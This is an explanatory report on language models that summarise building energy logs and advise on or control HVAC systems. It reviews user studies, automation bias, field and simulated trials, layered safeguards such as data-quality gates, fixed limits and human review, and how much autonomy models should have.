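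### A role-playing experiment with 85 people

*Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng, 2026) is the most detailed study of people using a language model on building energy data. Between February and May 2025, 85 people each played a homeowner who wanted lower energy bills. They had to find the five best feasible changes in behaviour by talking to GPT-4o, with no time limit. The researchers had uploaded readings from a real home in Austin, Texas, taken every 15 minutes in July and August for each appliance or circuit.

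Before the experiment, the participants rated their own knowledge of home energy and their AI literacy, meaning experience and skill with tools such as ChatGPT. The researchers split them at the median on each scale, making four groups.

The researchers also prepared reference conclusions. They worked out each appliance's average power, how often it ran, how regular its hours were and whether it affected comfort, with a separate analysis for the hours when electricity was expensive. They then chose five targets (the air conditioning, pool pump, electric car charger, dishwasher and water heater) and seven strategies for them. Three of the strategies were for the air conditioning: using fans alongside it, changing the setpoint by 1 to 2 °F, and cooling the house before the expensive hours. GPT-4o-mini compared each participant's conclusions with this list, and the researchers checked its results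 by hand.

| Energy knowledge | AI literacy | People | Target appliances found | Reference strategies matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 28 | 69% | 59% |
| Low | High | 24 | 77% | 62% |
| High | Low | 12 | 63% | 52% |
| High | High | 21 | 76% | 57% |

Knowing more about energy did not produce visibly better answers, although with only 12 people in one group the study could have missed a moderate effect. People with high AI literacy found more of the target appliances, by about nine percentage points, or roughly half an appliance out of five. This was the only one of 20 measures on which the groups differed significantly (p = 0.037). With 20 measures and a 5% threshold, one such result would be expected by chance alone, so the evidence that AI literacy helps is weak. Jung and colleagues treat it as the main difference between users, but the lack of a visible benefit from energy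 knowledge is at least as interesting.

The reference list is also debatable. The researchers themselves rated the washing machine's potential for savings as moderate and the dishwasher's as low to moderate, but only the dishwasher is on the list. A participant who chose the washing machine would have lost marks for a reasonable answer.

In the conversations, the median prompt had about 16 words, and GPT-4o's replies were roughly 12 times as long as the prompts. Participants almost never discussed how often an appliance ran or how it worked, and left that to the model. They could not directly access the readings during the conversation, so even an expert could not easily have checked a figure. Only five of the 85 participants said they had trouble understanding the replies.

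Two ten-turn conversations with GPT-4o had very different results. In one, GPT-4o's recommendations did not match its own analysis. The participant asked for the tariff, the saving from each appliance and the total for a year, but never questioned the recommendations, and the conclusions matched only 20% of the reference answers. In the other, the participant rejected a suggestion about the refrigerator, proposed ceiling fans and asked whether running the pool pump less would affect the water. GPT-4o revised its advice, and the conclusions matched the reference answers completely.

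The experiment included no planted errors, so it can't show how often people accept a wrong number. The participants also didn't live in the house. A resident might notice at once that nobody was home on the day of a supposed peak.

### Over-reliance on automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error it causes, errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. An operator makes an error of commission by shortening the ventilation hours because of a false saving, and an error of omission by never looking for the meter outage that the summary leaves out.

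The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. For a building operator, the extra work might be finding the right meter, exporting a week of readings and looking up the weather.

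Warning people that a language model makes mistakes does not ensure that they will notice them. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), marketing and sales professionals reviewed analyses of marketing data produced by a language model. The researchers repeatedly told them that the AI often made mistakes and asked them to look for errors. They still frequently missed serious flaws, many of which required no technical knowledge to spot. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) reports similar behaviour among people with little experience of making charts, who used ChatGPT to create and interpret them. Several said they trusted the charts because they looked clear, even when the design was flawed, and the researchers found only three attempts to verify the data.

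These participants were not engineers working on their own equipment, which may make a large difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested online crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their real jobs. An engineer who has run a building for ten years would probably question a summary in which the building's largest chiller was off all July.

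However, an engineer responsible for 30 unfamiliar buildings has less of this knowledge. Time pressure may make matters worse, but the evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, concludes from earlier research that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

No published study appears to have tested whether building operators accept wrong summaries. The nearest evidence comes from the InsightBuild trial, where facility managers preferred fluent explanations, but that preference does not show that they would act on them. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) acknowledges the same gap in its own field. Much of its argument assumes that a well-written but wrong account misleads an operator, and it suggests that even a study with about ten people would help to test this.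 A similar study with building operators would be inexpensive. Researchers could give operators ten summaries, three with planted errors, and record which charts they open and what they change.

### What each kind of error can lead to

The table follows the five errors defined at the start through to their likely consequences. The cases are invented.

| Error | What the operator does | Consequence | What might reveal it |
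|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated value: night-time demand of 21 kW becomes 12 kW | Leaves the night schedule alone | Equipment keeps running for nobody | A look at the meter at night |
| False trend: steady room temperatures "climbed all week" | Lowers the cooling setpoint | Cold staff and higher electricity use | Complaints, often within a day |
| Omission: the summary leaves out a boiler that ran all weekend | Nothing | The same waste every weekend | The gas bill, weeks later |
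| Unsupported cause: "a leaking valve raised gas use" | Calls a technician | A bill of $750 to $1,500 and no leak | The technician's report |
| Unsafe advice: "close the outdoor-air dampers" in a crowded room | Closes them | Stale air, headaches and easier spread of infection | A working carbon dioxide sensor |

Errors that make people too cold or too hot tend to get corrected because someone complains. Wasted energy doesn't prompt complaints. Stale air is harder to notice than cold air because the people in the room get used to it, and bacteria in a lukewarm water tank may go unnoticed until someone falls ill. An operator who judges advice by the number of complaints will therefore learn to distrust the false temperature trend but may never find out about the boiler.

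Operators can also miss a fault that their software detected correctly. Many buildings have conventional fault detection software, and a vendor may add a language model to interpret its results. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) tested this arrangement in industrial fault diagnosis. The models sometimes copied the diagnostic tool's mistakes, but more often they kept their own wrong diagnosis when the tool had the right one. If the same happened in a building, the operator would read a confident summary without learning that the conventional software had found the fault.

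*Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid. Suppose that 2% of a company's weekly building summaries cover a real fault, that the model reports 90% of those faults, and that it raises a false alarm in 10% of the other summaries. Out of 1,000 summaries, 18 would contain a correct warning and 98 a false one, so only about one warning in six would be real. An operator who has investigated five false warnings in a row has good reason to ignore the next, even though it may be real.

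The operator's distrust would be reasonable despite the 90% detection rate. Because real faults are rare, reducing the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% would increase trust far more than detecting the last few faults. Close to half of the warnings would then be real.

### A false saving spreads to ten offices

Suppose the manager of the invented office accepts the summary and reports a saving of 17%, or about 70 kWh a day, to the company that owns the building. The company then stops the ventilation an hour earlier in its ten similar offices too. If each office's fans draw 5 kW, the real saving is about 5 kWh a day per office.

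| | According to the report | More likely |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per office each working day | 70 kWh | 5 kWh |
| Ten offices, 250 working days a year | 175,000 kWh | 12,500 kWh |
| Value at $0.15 per kWh | $26,250 a year | $1,875 a year |
| Time to recover ten technician visits at $750 to $1,500 each | 3 to 7 months | 4 to 8 years |

The company's energy report now overstates the saving fourteenfold. The following year's bills should show that most of the reported saving did not happen, but a mild winter or a drop in staff numbers could hide the shortfall.

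In one of the ten offices, 20 people regularly work for an hour after the new stopping time in a room with a floor area of 150 m² and a 3 m ceiling. With the ventilation off and no air leaking in or out, their breath adds about 800 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide in that hour. If the room was at 930 ppm when the fans stopped, it would reach about 1,730 ppm. Some air does leak in, so the true figure would be lower. The summary that led to the new stopping time covered a different building, so it could not have included these people.

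Once the original office's meter works for a full week, daily use in the same weather should be about 420 kWh, which is 25% above the false average of 336 kWh. The next summary may report this rise as a fan fault, and a technician will find nothing wrong with the fans. Nobody has checked the meter's connection, because neither summary mentioned the outage.

The manager may then decide that the summaries are useless, even though the arithmetic in both was correct and one bad reading caused the whole problem.

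### The Office-in-the-Loop trial

Acting on a model's output can produce good results, at least under supervision. Only four of the 66 studies that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed reached the pilot stage, and two of those describe the same trial. *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 could choose heating settings for a real office in Yokohama, Japan. The model proposed temperatures instead of writing a weekly summary, so the trial is evidence about acting on generated advice, not about reading reports.

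The office covered 322 m², had seven HVAC units and held about 19 people on an average day. Every two hours between 8:00 and 18:00, GPT-4 received the room and outdoor temperatures, the current settings, an estimate of each unit's electricity use and the workers' comfort ratings. It then proposed a temperature for each unit or switched the unit off. In a second version, GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, also described a map showing where people were and which areas were warm.

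The baseline was the system's ordinary automatic mode with a fixed setting of 23 °C. Workers rated their comfort on a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (comfortable) to +3 (hot). The discomfort score in the table is the root mean square of those ratings, so lower scores are better and large deviations count more.

| Control | Electricity per day | Saving | Discomfort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 23 °C | 82.40 kWh | – | 1.180 |
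| GPT-4 | 42.92 kWh | 47.9% | 0.869 |
| GPT-4 with the map | 53.58 kWh | 35.0% | 0.874 |

Comfort improved by about 26% in both versions while electricity use fell. After adjusting for outdoor temperature and the number of people, Sawada and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 saved 49.5 kWh a day, with a 95% range of 41.4 to 57.6 kWh. The unadjusted difference was smaller, at 39.5 kWh, probably because the days under GPT-4 were colder.

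The two test periods in Neubauer and colleagues' trial, from 15 January to 9 February and from 26 February to 8 March, add up to 38 calendar days including weekends. The reported length of about 7.5 weeks includes the gap of more than two weeks between them. The error ranges in the regression imply about 29 days of data, and the published averages are consistent with only five or six baseline days, so a few unusual days could shift the baseline noticeably.

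A larger doubt is whether the saving depended on GPT-4. On the morning of 7 March, GPT-4 set the units to between 20 and 22 °C, and by 16:00 it had switched off four of the seven. A building previously kept at a constant 23 °C will use less heat at settings like these, whoever chooses them. The trial did not compare GPT-4 with a simple rule, such as holding 20 °C and switching units off once an area is warm enough. It is good evidence that the office had been wasting energy at 23 °C, but much weaker evidence that a language model was needed to reduce the waste.

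The comfort result has weaknesses too. The paper thanks all members of the lead author's centre at Mitsubishi Electric for taking part, so many of the ratings probably came from colleagues who knew about the project. Few people gave ratings early in the morning, and some areas had none at times. Without the map, GPT-4 could switch off the heating in an area where people were working, because it had no ratings or other sign that they were there. As with the meter outage, the mistake is to treat missing data as a sign that nothing is happening.

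Sawada and colleagues used three safeguards. The prompt limited settings to a range such as 18 to 26 °C, the system ran each request ten times and used the most frequent answer, and people checked the temperatures before entering them by hand. The system repeated each request because, in an early test with a cooling target of 22 °C, GPT-4 called for more cooling in a room at 19 °C than in one at 23 °C, and only about 30% of the trials ranked the rooms consistently. Since people checked the settings throughout, the trial can't show how the system would perform unattended.

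Running the system cost $3.62 a day, including the image model. At $0.15 per kWh, the 28.8 kWh that the map version saved would be worth about $4.30, only slightly more than the running cost. Model prices have since fallen a great deal, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle now.

### Harm and responsibility

Published research is a poor guide to how often generated building advice has caused harm. The four pilots cover only three field deployments, and none of the 66 studies let a model act alone where equipment or health was at serious risk. Neubauer and colleagues also reviewed only peer-reviewed papers, which they acknowledge may leave out failed deployments. Incidents would also be hard to trace. If an operator follows bad advice and a coil freezes, the building's log records the changed schedule and the burst pipe, but not the generated advice that led to the change.

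Legal responsibility depends on the country and the kind of harm. In Great Britain, the Workplace (Health, Safety and Welfare) Regulations 1992 require employers to provide enough fresh air and a reasonable indoor temperature. The same duties apply to anyone else who controls a workplace, such as a building owner, to the extent of that control. The regulations contain no exception for someone who followed a computer's advice. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also requires employees, including building operators, to take reasonable care for the safety of people their work affects.

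A vendor may also be liable. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If defective software injures someone, its maker can owe compensation even if another person's action contributed to the injury. A vendor therefore could not avoid liability simply because the operator closed the dampers.

But the directive also states that information is not a product. A vendor could argue that a generated summary is only information, while an injured worker could argue that it is the output of defective software. Courts have not yet settled the question.

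The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of wasted electricity, or damage to property used only for professional purposes, such as an office's heating coil. For those losses, an owner would normally have to rely on the contract with the vendor. The company that copied the ventilation schedule to ten offices would have to show that the vendor had promised accurate savings figures and that the error came from the vendor's software, not the company's own faulty meter.

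## Checks between the summary and the building's controls

Building owners may be unable to make a vendor pay for losses caused by bad advice, so they have good reason to catch it before it reaches the equipment. Safeguards can apply to the sensor data, the generated text or the resulting control action, but each stops only some errors.

### Checks on the data and the text

A data-quality gate is code that tests the readings before anything else uses them. It can count the readings, look for values that never change and compare the main meter with the smaller meters below it. For the invented office, a simple rule could flag any working day below 100 kWh, since the lowest normal day was 398 kWh. That rule catches a dead meter but misses a short fault or a slowly drifting sensor. For example, a two-hour outage at 30 kW takes 60 kWh off a 420 kWh day, and the remaining 360 kWh looks like a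 quiet day.

If the gate silently deletes Wednesday's doubtful zero, the weekly totals will still show a false fall. The zero could also be real, if the building lost power. It is safer to leave Wednesday out of the comparison and have code add a sentence about it to the summary.

The model can also write a placeholder for a figure, such as the week's average, and leave code to insert the number. This prevents the model from miscopying the figure, but it can still write a false sentence around a correct number. Inserting the figures with code would not have prevented the error of the fault detector that described an airflow of 1,000 as well above a maximum of 1,000. To prevent such errors, code also has to choose comparison words such as "rose" and "above".

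Linking each claim to its readings lets the reader check the sensor point, time period and calculation behind it. Software can block any figure that has no link, which removes invented ones. Unsupported causal claims can still get through, because a link to real temperature readings doesn't show that temperature caused anything. Links also don't reveal what the summary left out.

One line in the prompt can give a model permission to abstain. In the tests described earlier, abstention worked well when readings were missing but much less reliably when the question was about causes. The reply format also has to allow abstention. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, asked four language models whether commands to industrial machines were safe, and accepted only "allow" or "deny" as answers. When the models had the safety rules but not the machine's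 current condition, one gave no clear verdict in 15 of 50 cases and another in 37. Some replies mentioned the missing values, although the counts also include formatting failures and disagreement between repeated answers. The paper recommends letting the model defer the decision.

### Checks on the action

Fixed limits outside the model are rules in ordinary software that accept or refuse a proposed setting, regardless of the model's explanation. Some are constant, such as a minimum temperature for stored hot water. Others depend on conditions in the building. Closing the outdoor-air dampers may be harmless in an empty office at night but harmful in a crowded one, so checking that command requires information about occupancy.

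Taukoor and colleagues tested this with 15 pairs of cases. In one pair, the command sets a machine's speed to 100 revolutions per minute, which is safe when a protective light beam is clear and unsafe when something blocks it. A model got a pair right only if it allowed the safe case and denied the unsafe one. None of the models could reliably tell the cases apart without information about the machine's condition. With that information, they got 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs right. A program that applied the rules directly got all 15 because the same rules defined the right answers.

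The models had only 7 to 24 billion parameters, and the researchers wrote the test themselves, so the scores are weak evidence about leading models. But no model can judge a command correctly in both conditions without knowing which one applies.

General-purpose safety filters were little help. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of 28 commands whose safety depended on the machine's condition. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of 49 harmless commands. Operators would probably switch off a filter that flagged more than half of their harmless commands.

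Limits also depend on accurate readings. In the office whose carbon dioxide sensor read 300 ppm too low, a rule against exceeding 1,000 ppm would have allowed the advice to halve the fresh air, because the predicted reading was 830 ppm. A rule requiring 10 litres of outdoor air per second for each person would have blocked it.

The framework by Misra and colleagues rejects a proposed action if it fails any of the required checks, which cover the evidence, the hazard, the model's authority, the procedure and the physical consequences. A large predicted saving can't make up for a failed check. The model also can't choose how far ahead the consequences are checked. In a building, a pipe may take a night to freeze and mould may take weeks to grow, so a check covering only the next hour would miss both.

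After the automatic limits are applied, a qualified person reviews the model's recommendations. This person may know things that the log leaves out, such as which staff stay late. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in six other countries, suggests putting a model's recommendations through the site's existing process for approving changes. It also suggests training staff to check outputs against other sensors and their own senses. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, including building management systems. Reviewers often miss errors that look plausible, especially if they see only the text.

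A fallback controller is ordinary automation that takes over when the model's reply is invalid, late or missing. It keeps the heating running through an internet outage, but it doesn't correct a valid but unwise setting. It also needs the original schedule, because if a model's change has overwritten it, the fallback will continue with the bad setting. Changes that expire after a set time avoid this problem.

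Logging helps an engineer find the source of an error later, though it doesn't prevent the error. A useful record includes the readings, the prompt, the reply, the model version and the name of whoever approved the change. CISA recommends that logs identify the AI system separately from people and other machines.

Measurement after the change tests whether the predicted saving happened. It is slow, and it detects only what someone measures.

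### The false saving at each safeguard

In the two-week office example, the summary reports a 17% saving because of a meter outage.

| Safeguard | Effect on the false saving |
|---|---|
| Data-quality gate | Stops it by marking Wednesday's zero as doubtful |
| Figures inserted by code | Lets it through, because code correctly averages the five recorded values |
| Link to the readings | Stops it only if someone opens the daily chart |
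| Permission to abstain | May remove the claim that the new schedule caused the fall, but leaves the 17% |
| Fixed limits | Let the claim through, but can block an earlier stop while people are still in the office |
| Qualified review | Stops it if the reviewer notices that fans drawing 5 kW can't save 70 kWh in an hour |
| Fallback controller | No effect |
| Logging | No effect at first, but later shows that the average included a zero |
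| Measurement after the change | Exposes it weeks later, ideally before the company copies the schedule to ten offices |

Only the data-quality gate stops the false saving without relying on someone to notice it or waiting for weeks of new data. A system with inserted figures, fixed limits, a fallback and complete logs but no data-quality gate could still report the saving.

### Detection rules written by a model

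In another design, the model writes a detection rule once, an engineer reads and tests it, and ordinary software applies it to each new week of data. The same readings then always give the same result, and one careful review covers many weeks.

Lin and Hua (2025), in *Physics-Informed Large Language Models for HVAC Anomaly Detection with Autonomous Rule Generation*, tested PILLM, a system that uses a language model to write rules for detecting HVAC faults. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives descriptions of the sensors and a simple starting rule, then writes a varied set of Python rules, each with a short explanation of the physical idea behind it. After the system measures how well the rules perform, the model compares a better rule with a worse one and writes hints for improvement based on what each sensor physically measures. It then uses the hints to combine rules and refine the best ones over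 several rounds. A finished rule might look for temperature differences that don't fit the fan speed or the weather.

The test used a public Berkeley Lab dataset with faults such as stuck dampers, leaking heating coils and biased sensors.

| Method | What it does | Precision | Recall | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PILLM | A language model writes rules using physical descriptions | 0.968 | 0.859 | 0.926 |
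| ARGOS | A language model writes rules | 0.921 | 0.885 | 0.902 |
| LSTMAD | A conventional neural network looks for unusual readings | 0.861 | 0.781 | 0.818 |
| LLMAD | A language model looks for anomalies in its prompt | 0.045 | 0.835 | 0.083 |
| SigLLM | A language model predicts readings or looks for anomalies in its prompt | 0.012 | 0.502 | 0.021 |

A precision of 0.045 means about one alarm in 22 was right. Both rule-writing systems did far better than the two that gave the readings to a model.

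The benefit of the physical descriptions is less certain. The paper reports an F1 of 0.926 for PILLM, but its own formula gives 0.91 from the reported precision and recall, so PILLM barely beats ARGOS. Removing either of the two steps that use physical knowledge lowered F1 to about 0.87, which is better evidence that the steps help.

The scoring counted a fault as found if a rule flagged any moment of it, so a rule that flagged a month-long leak only on its last day would get full credit. The method also needs examples of known faults to tell good rules from bad ones, and few buildings have them. An engineer could instead add simulated faults to copies of the building's data.

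A bad rule will produce the same error every week, and even a good rule may start raising false alarms when the building's schedule changes. The rules therefore need retesting after any major change. Lin and Hua also want the system to write diagnoses, but their published scores cover only detection.

### What the review of 66 studies recommends

In their review, Neubauer and colleagues assess whether uses of language models in HVAC are ready for real buildings. On 1 April 2026 they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for peer-reviewed work in English from 2023 onwards. The search returned 142 records, and they kept the 66 studies that dealt with HVAC operations and reported some form of evaluation.

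One reviewer coded each study by task, method, type of evidence, readiness and who makes the final decision. Almost half of the studies (32) concern computer models of buildings. Another 15 concern control, nine fault detection, seven comfort and three load forecasting.

A use counted as "ready now" only if it had sustained or repeated operation in real buildings under human oversight, and none did. Three studies were "near-term", meaning that they had shown a use to be feasible but it still needed work such as further field tests. The other 63 were "research-only". Two of the near-term studies describe the Office-in-the-Loop trial, and the third describes a system that extracts information from building documents. Neither of these two systems summarizes sensor logs.

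The review also defines four levels of responsibility. The examples here are invented.

| Level | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Makes a recommendation, and a person decides and acts | Suggests a later start for the heating |
| Reviewed output | Produces something that a person reviews before use | Writes a detection rule |
| Low-risk autonomy | Issues commands where little is at stake | Adjusts a room's setpoint by 1 °C |
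| High-risk autonomy | Issues commands that affect safety | Shuts down a boiler in an emergency |

Four studies gave the model low-risk autonomy, and none gave it high-risk autonomy.

Neubauer and colleagues also identify six recurring failures and recommend six safeguards as a minimum for any deployment. The table matches the failures to the safeguards as the review does.

| Failure | Recommended safeguards |
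|---|---|
| Unreliable reasoning, even when the answer is right | Logging, and tests on real building data |
| Hidden mistakes in generated code | Answers based on trusted documents, metadata or logs |
| Building models that run but are wrong | Answers based on trusted sources, and tests on real building data |
| Convincing explanations that are false | Human review before any action that affects safety |
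| Replies too slow for real-time control | Fixed limits outside the model, and a fallback or manual override |
| Dependence on a supplier's model, which may change without notice | A fallback or manual override, and logging |

The list is sensible, but for energy advice the minimum should also include a separate check on incoming readings and a measurement after a change. The false 17% saving would meet the requirement for a trusted source, since the figure comes from the building's own log.

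The review suggests supervised trials of five uses: cleaning up point names, answering questions from building documents, explaining the decisions of conventional controllers, helping engineers build energy models and training technicians. The list does not include weekly summaries of sensor data.

No second reviewer checked the review's coding, although readiness is partly a matter of judgement. Members of the review team also co-wrote the near-term study on building documents, which they disclose. The review covers only peer-reviewed work indexed by 31 March 2026, so it leaves out preprints, commercial products and later studies. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were the most common models in the 66 studies, and both are now old. The finding that nothing was ready therefore applies to published field evidence up to that date and is only weak evidence of what current models can do, though even better models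 would still need field tests.

### Advice or control within limits

Researchers and official bodies disagree about how much control a model should have. Neubauer and colleagues conclude that current evidence mainly supports using models to handle information and advise people. The CISA guidance goes further, stating that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It recommends limiting AI control without a person involved, because problems can grow before operators notice them. The guidance is voluntary and written for critical infrastructure, so it doesn't prohibit automatic thermostat changes in an office.

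When the summary software only gives advice, a strong technical safeguard is to send it the building's data without giving it a connection back to the controls. The software then can't change a setting itself, although a wrong summary may still mislead someone.

Studies such as *ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026) support giving language models more autonomy. In a simulated office with five zones, an OpenAI model chose heating and cooling setpoints every 15 minutes. It received the current readings, a map of the building's equipment and the previous ten steps. Software checked that heating setpoints stayed between 12 and 23.25 °C and cooling setpoints between 23.25 and 30 °C. If a reply failed the check, fixed rules took over.

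The researchers compared five controllers over one week in each of six combinations of place and season. ThermoLLM ranked first in all six when energy and comfort had equal weight. It used less energy and caused less discomfort than a conventional predictive controller every time. Five repeats of the same week gave almost identical energy use, averaging 304.8 kWh with a standard deviation of 0.27 kWh.

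The comparison with fixed rules is less clear. The table shows the share of readings from occupied zones that were outside the comfort range.

| Place | January, fixed rules | January, ThermoLLM | June, fixed rules | June, ThermoLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 62% | 5% | 18% | 20% |
| New York | 57% | 6% | 20% | 21% |
| Arizona | 21% | 9% | 8% | 10% |

In June, the fixed rules caused slightly less discomfort than ThermoLLM, which ranked higher because it used less energy. In January, the fixed rules were the worst of the five controllers on both measures. They seem to have changed only with the season, so they would have heated empty rooms as much as occupied ones. A simple rule that lowered the heating in empty rooms would have been a fairer comparison.

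The fallback took over in only 0.07% of decisions, or about once every two weeks, so the replies almost always had the right format and stayed within the limits. But the limits are wide enough that a reply could pass and still be unsafe. A heating setpoint of 12 °C in an occupied room in January would have passed. The tests also didn't include faulty sensors, which are one of the main dangers in a real building.

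How much a person can review depends on how often the system acts. Bhatt and colleagues' controller makes a decision every 15 minutes, or 672 a week, each with ten settings. Nobody can review all of those, so the engineer has to review the limits instead. A weekly recommendation to change a schedule is a single decision that a person can consider properly, so the case for keeping weekly advice under human control is strong. It is weaker for small comfort adjustments, where a field trial with narrow limits would be reasonable.

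Misra and colleagues offer a way to combine the two approaches. Their framework has three levels of authority: giving advice, proposing actions for approval and acting within set limits. A model can lose authority when the evidence gets worse, but it can't gain any by arguing that wider action is necessary. In a building, a model might normally be allowed to move a setpoint by 1 °C, but be limited to giving advice whenever a sensor fails the data-quality gate.

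### The cost of checking

Checking a summary can take as long as the work it was meant to replace. Verifying ten claims at two minutes each takes 20 minutes. If an engineer could have read the building's charts in that time, the summary saves no time.

At an assumed labour cost of $50 an hour, full checking for 20 minutes a week would cost about $870 a year for each building. The ventilation change in the invented office would save an estimated $25 to $350 a year, which is less than the checking would cost. If code verified the figures and trends, a person might need to check only the stated cause and the recommended action. That would take four minutes a week and cost about $170 a year, which could be worthwhile if the summary also led to other savings.

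An operator with 30 buildings could also check three randomly chosen summaries in full each week, which would take an hour. These checks would miss most individual errors, but after a year they would give an error rate based on 156 summaries. They would also help staff stay in practice, since CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills people need when the system fails.

Computing costs also matter, at least in small buildings. Bhatt and colleagues report that the model cost an average of $13.25 per week of simulated control. That would buy 88 kWh at $0.15 per kWh, and the office's HVAC system used about 305 kWh in the June week in Arizona, so even a 20% energy saving would not have covered the model's cost. A weekly summary needs far fewer model calls, so the engineer's time is likely to cost more than the computing.
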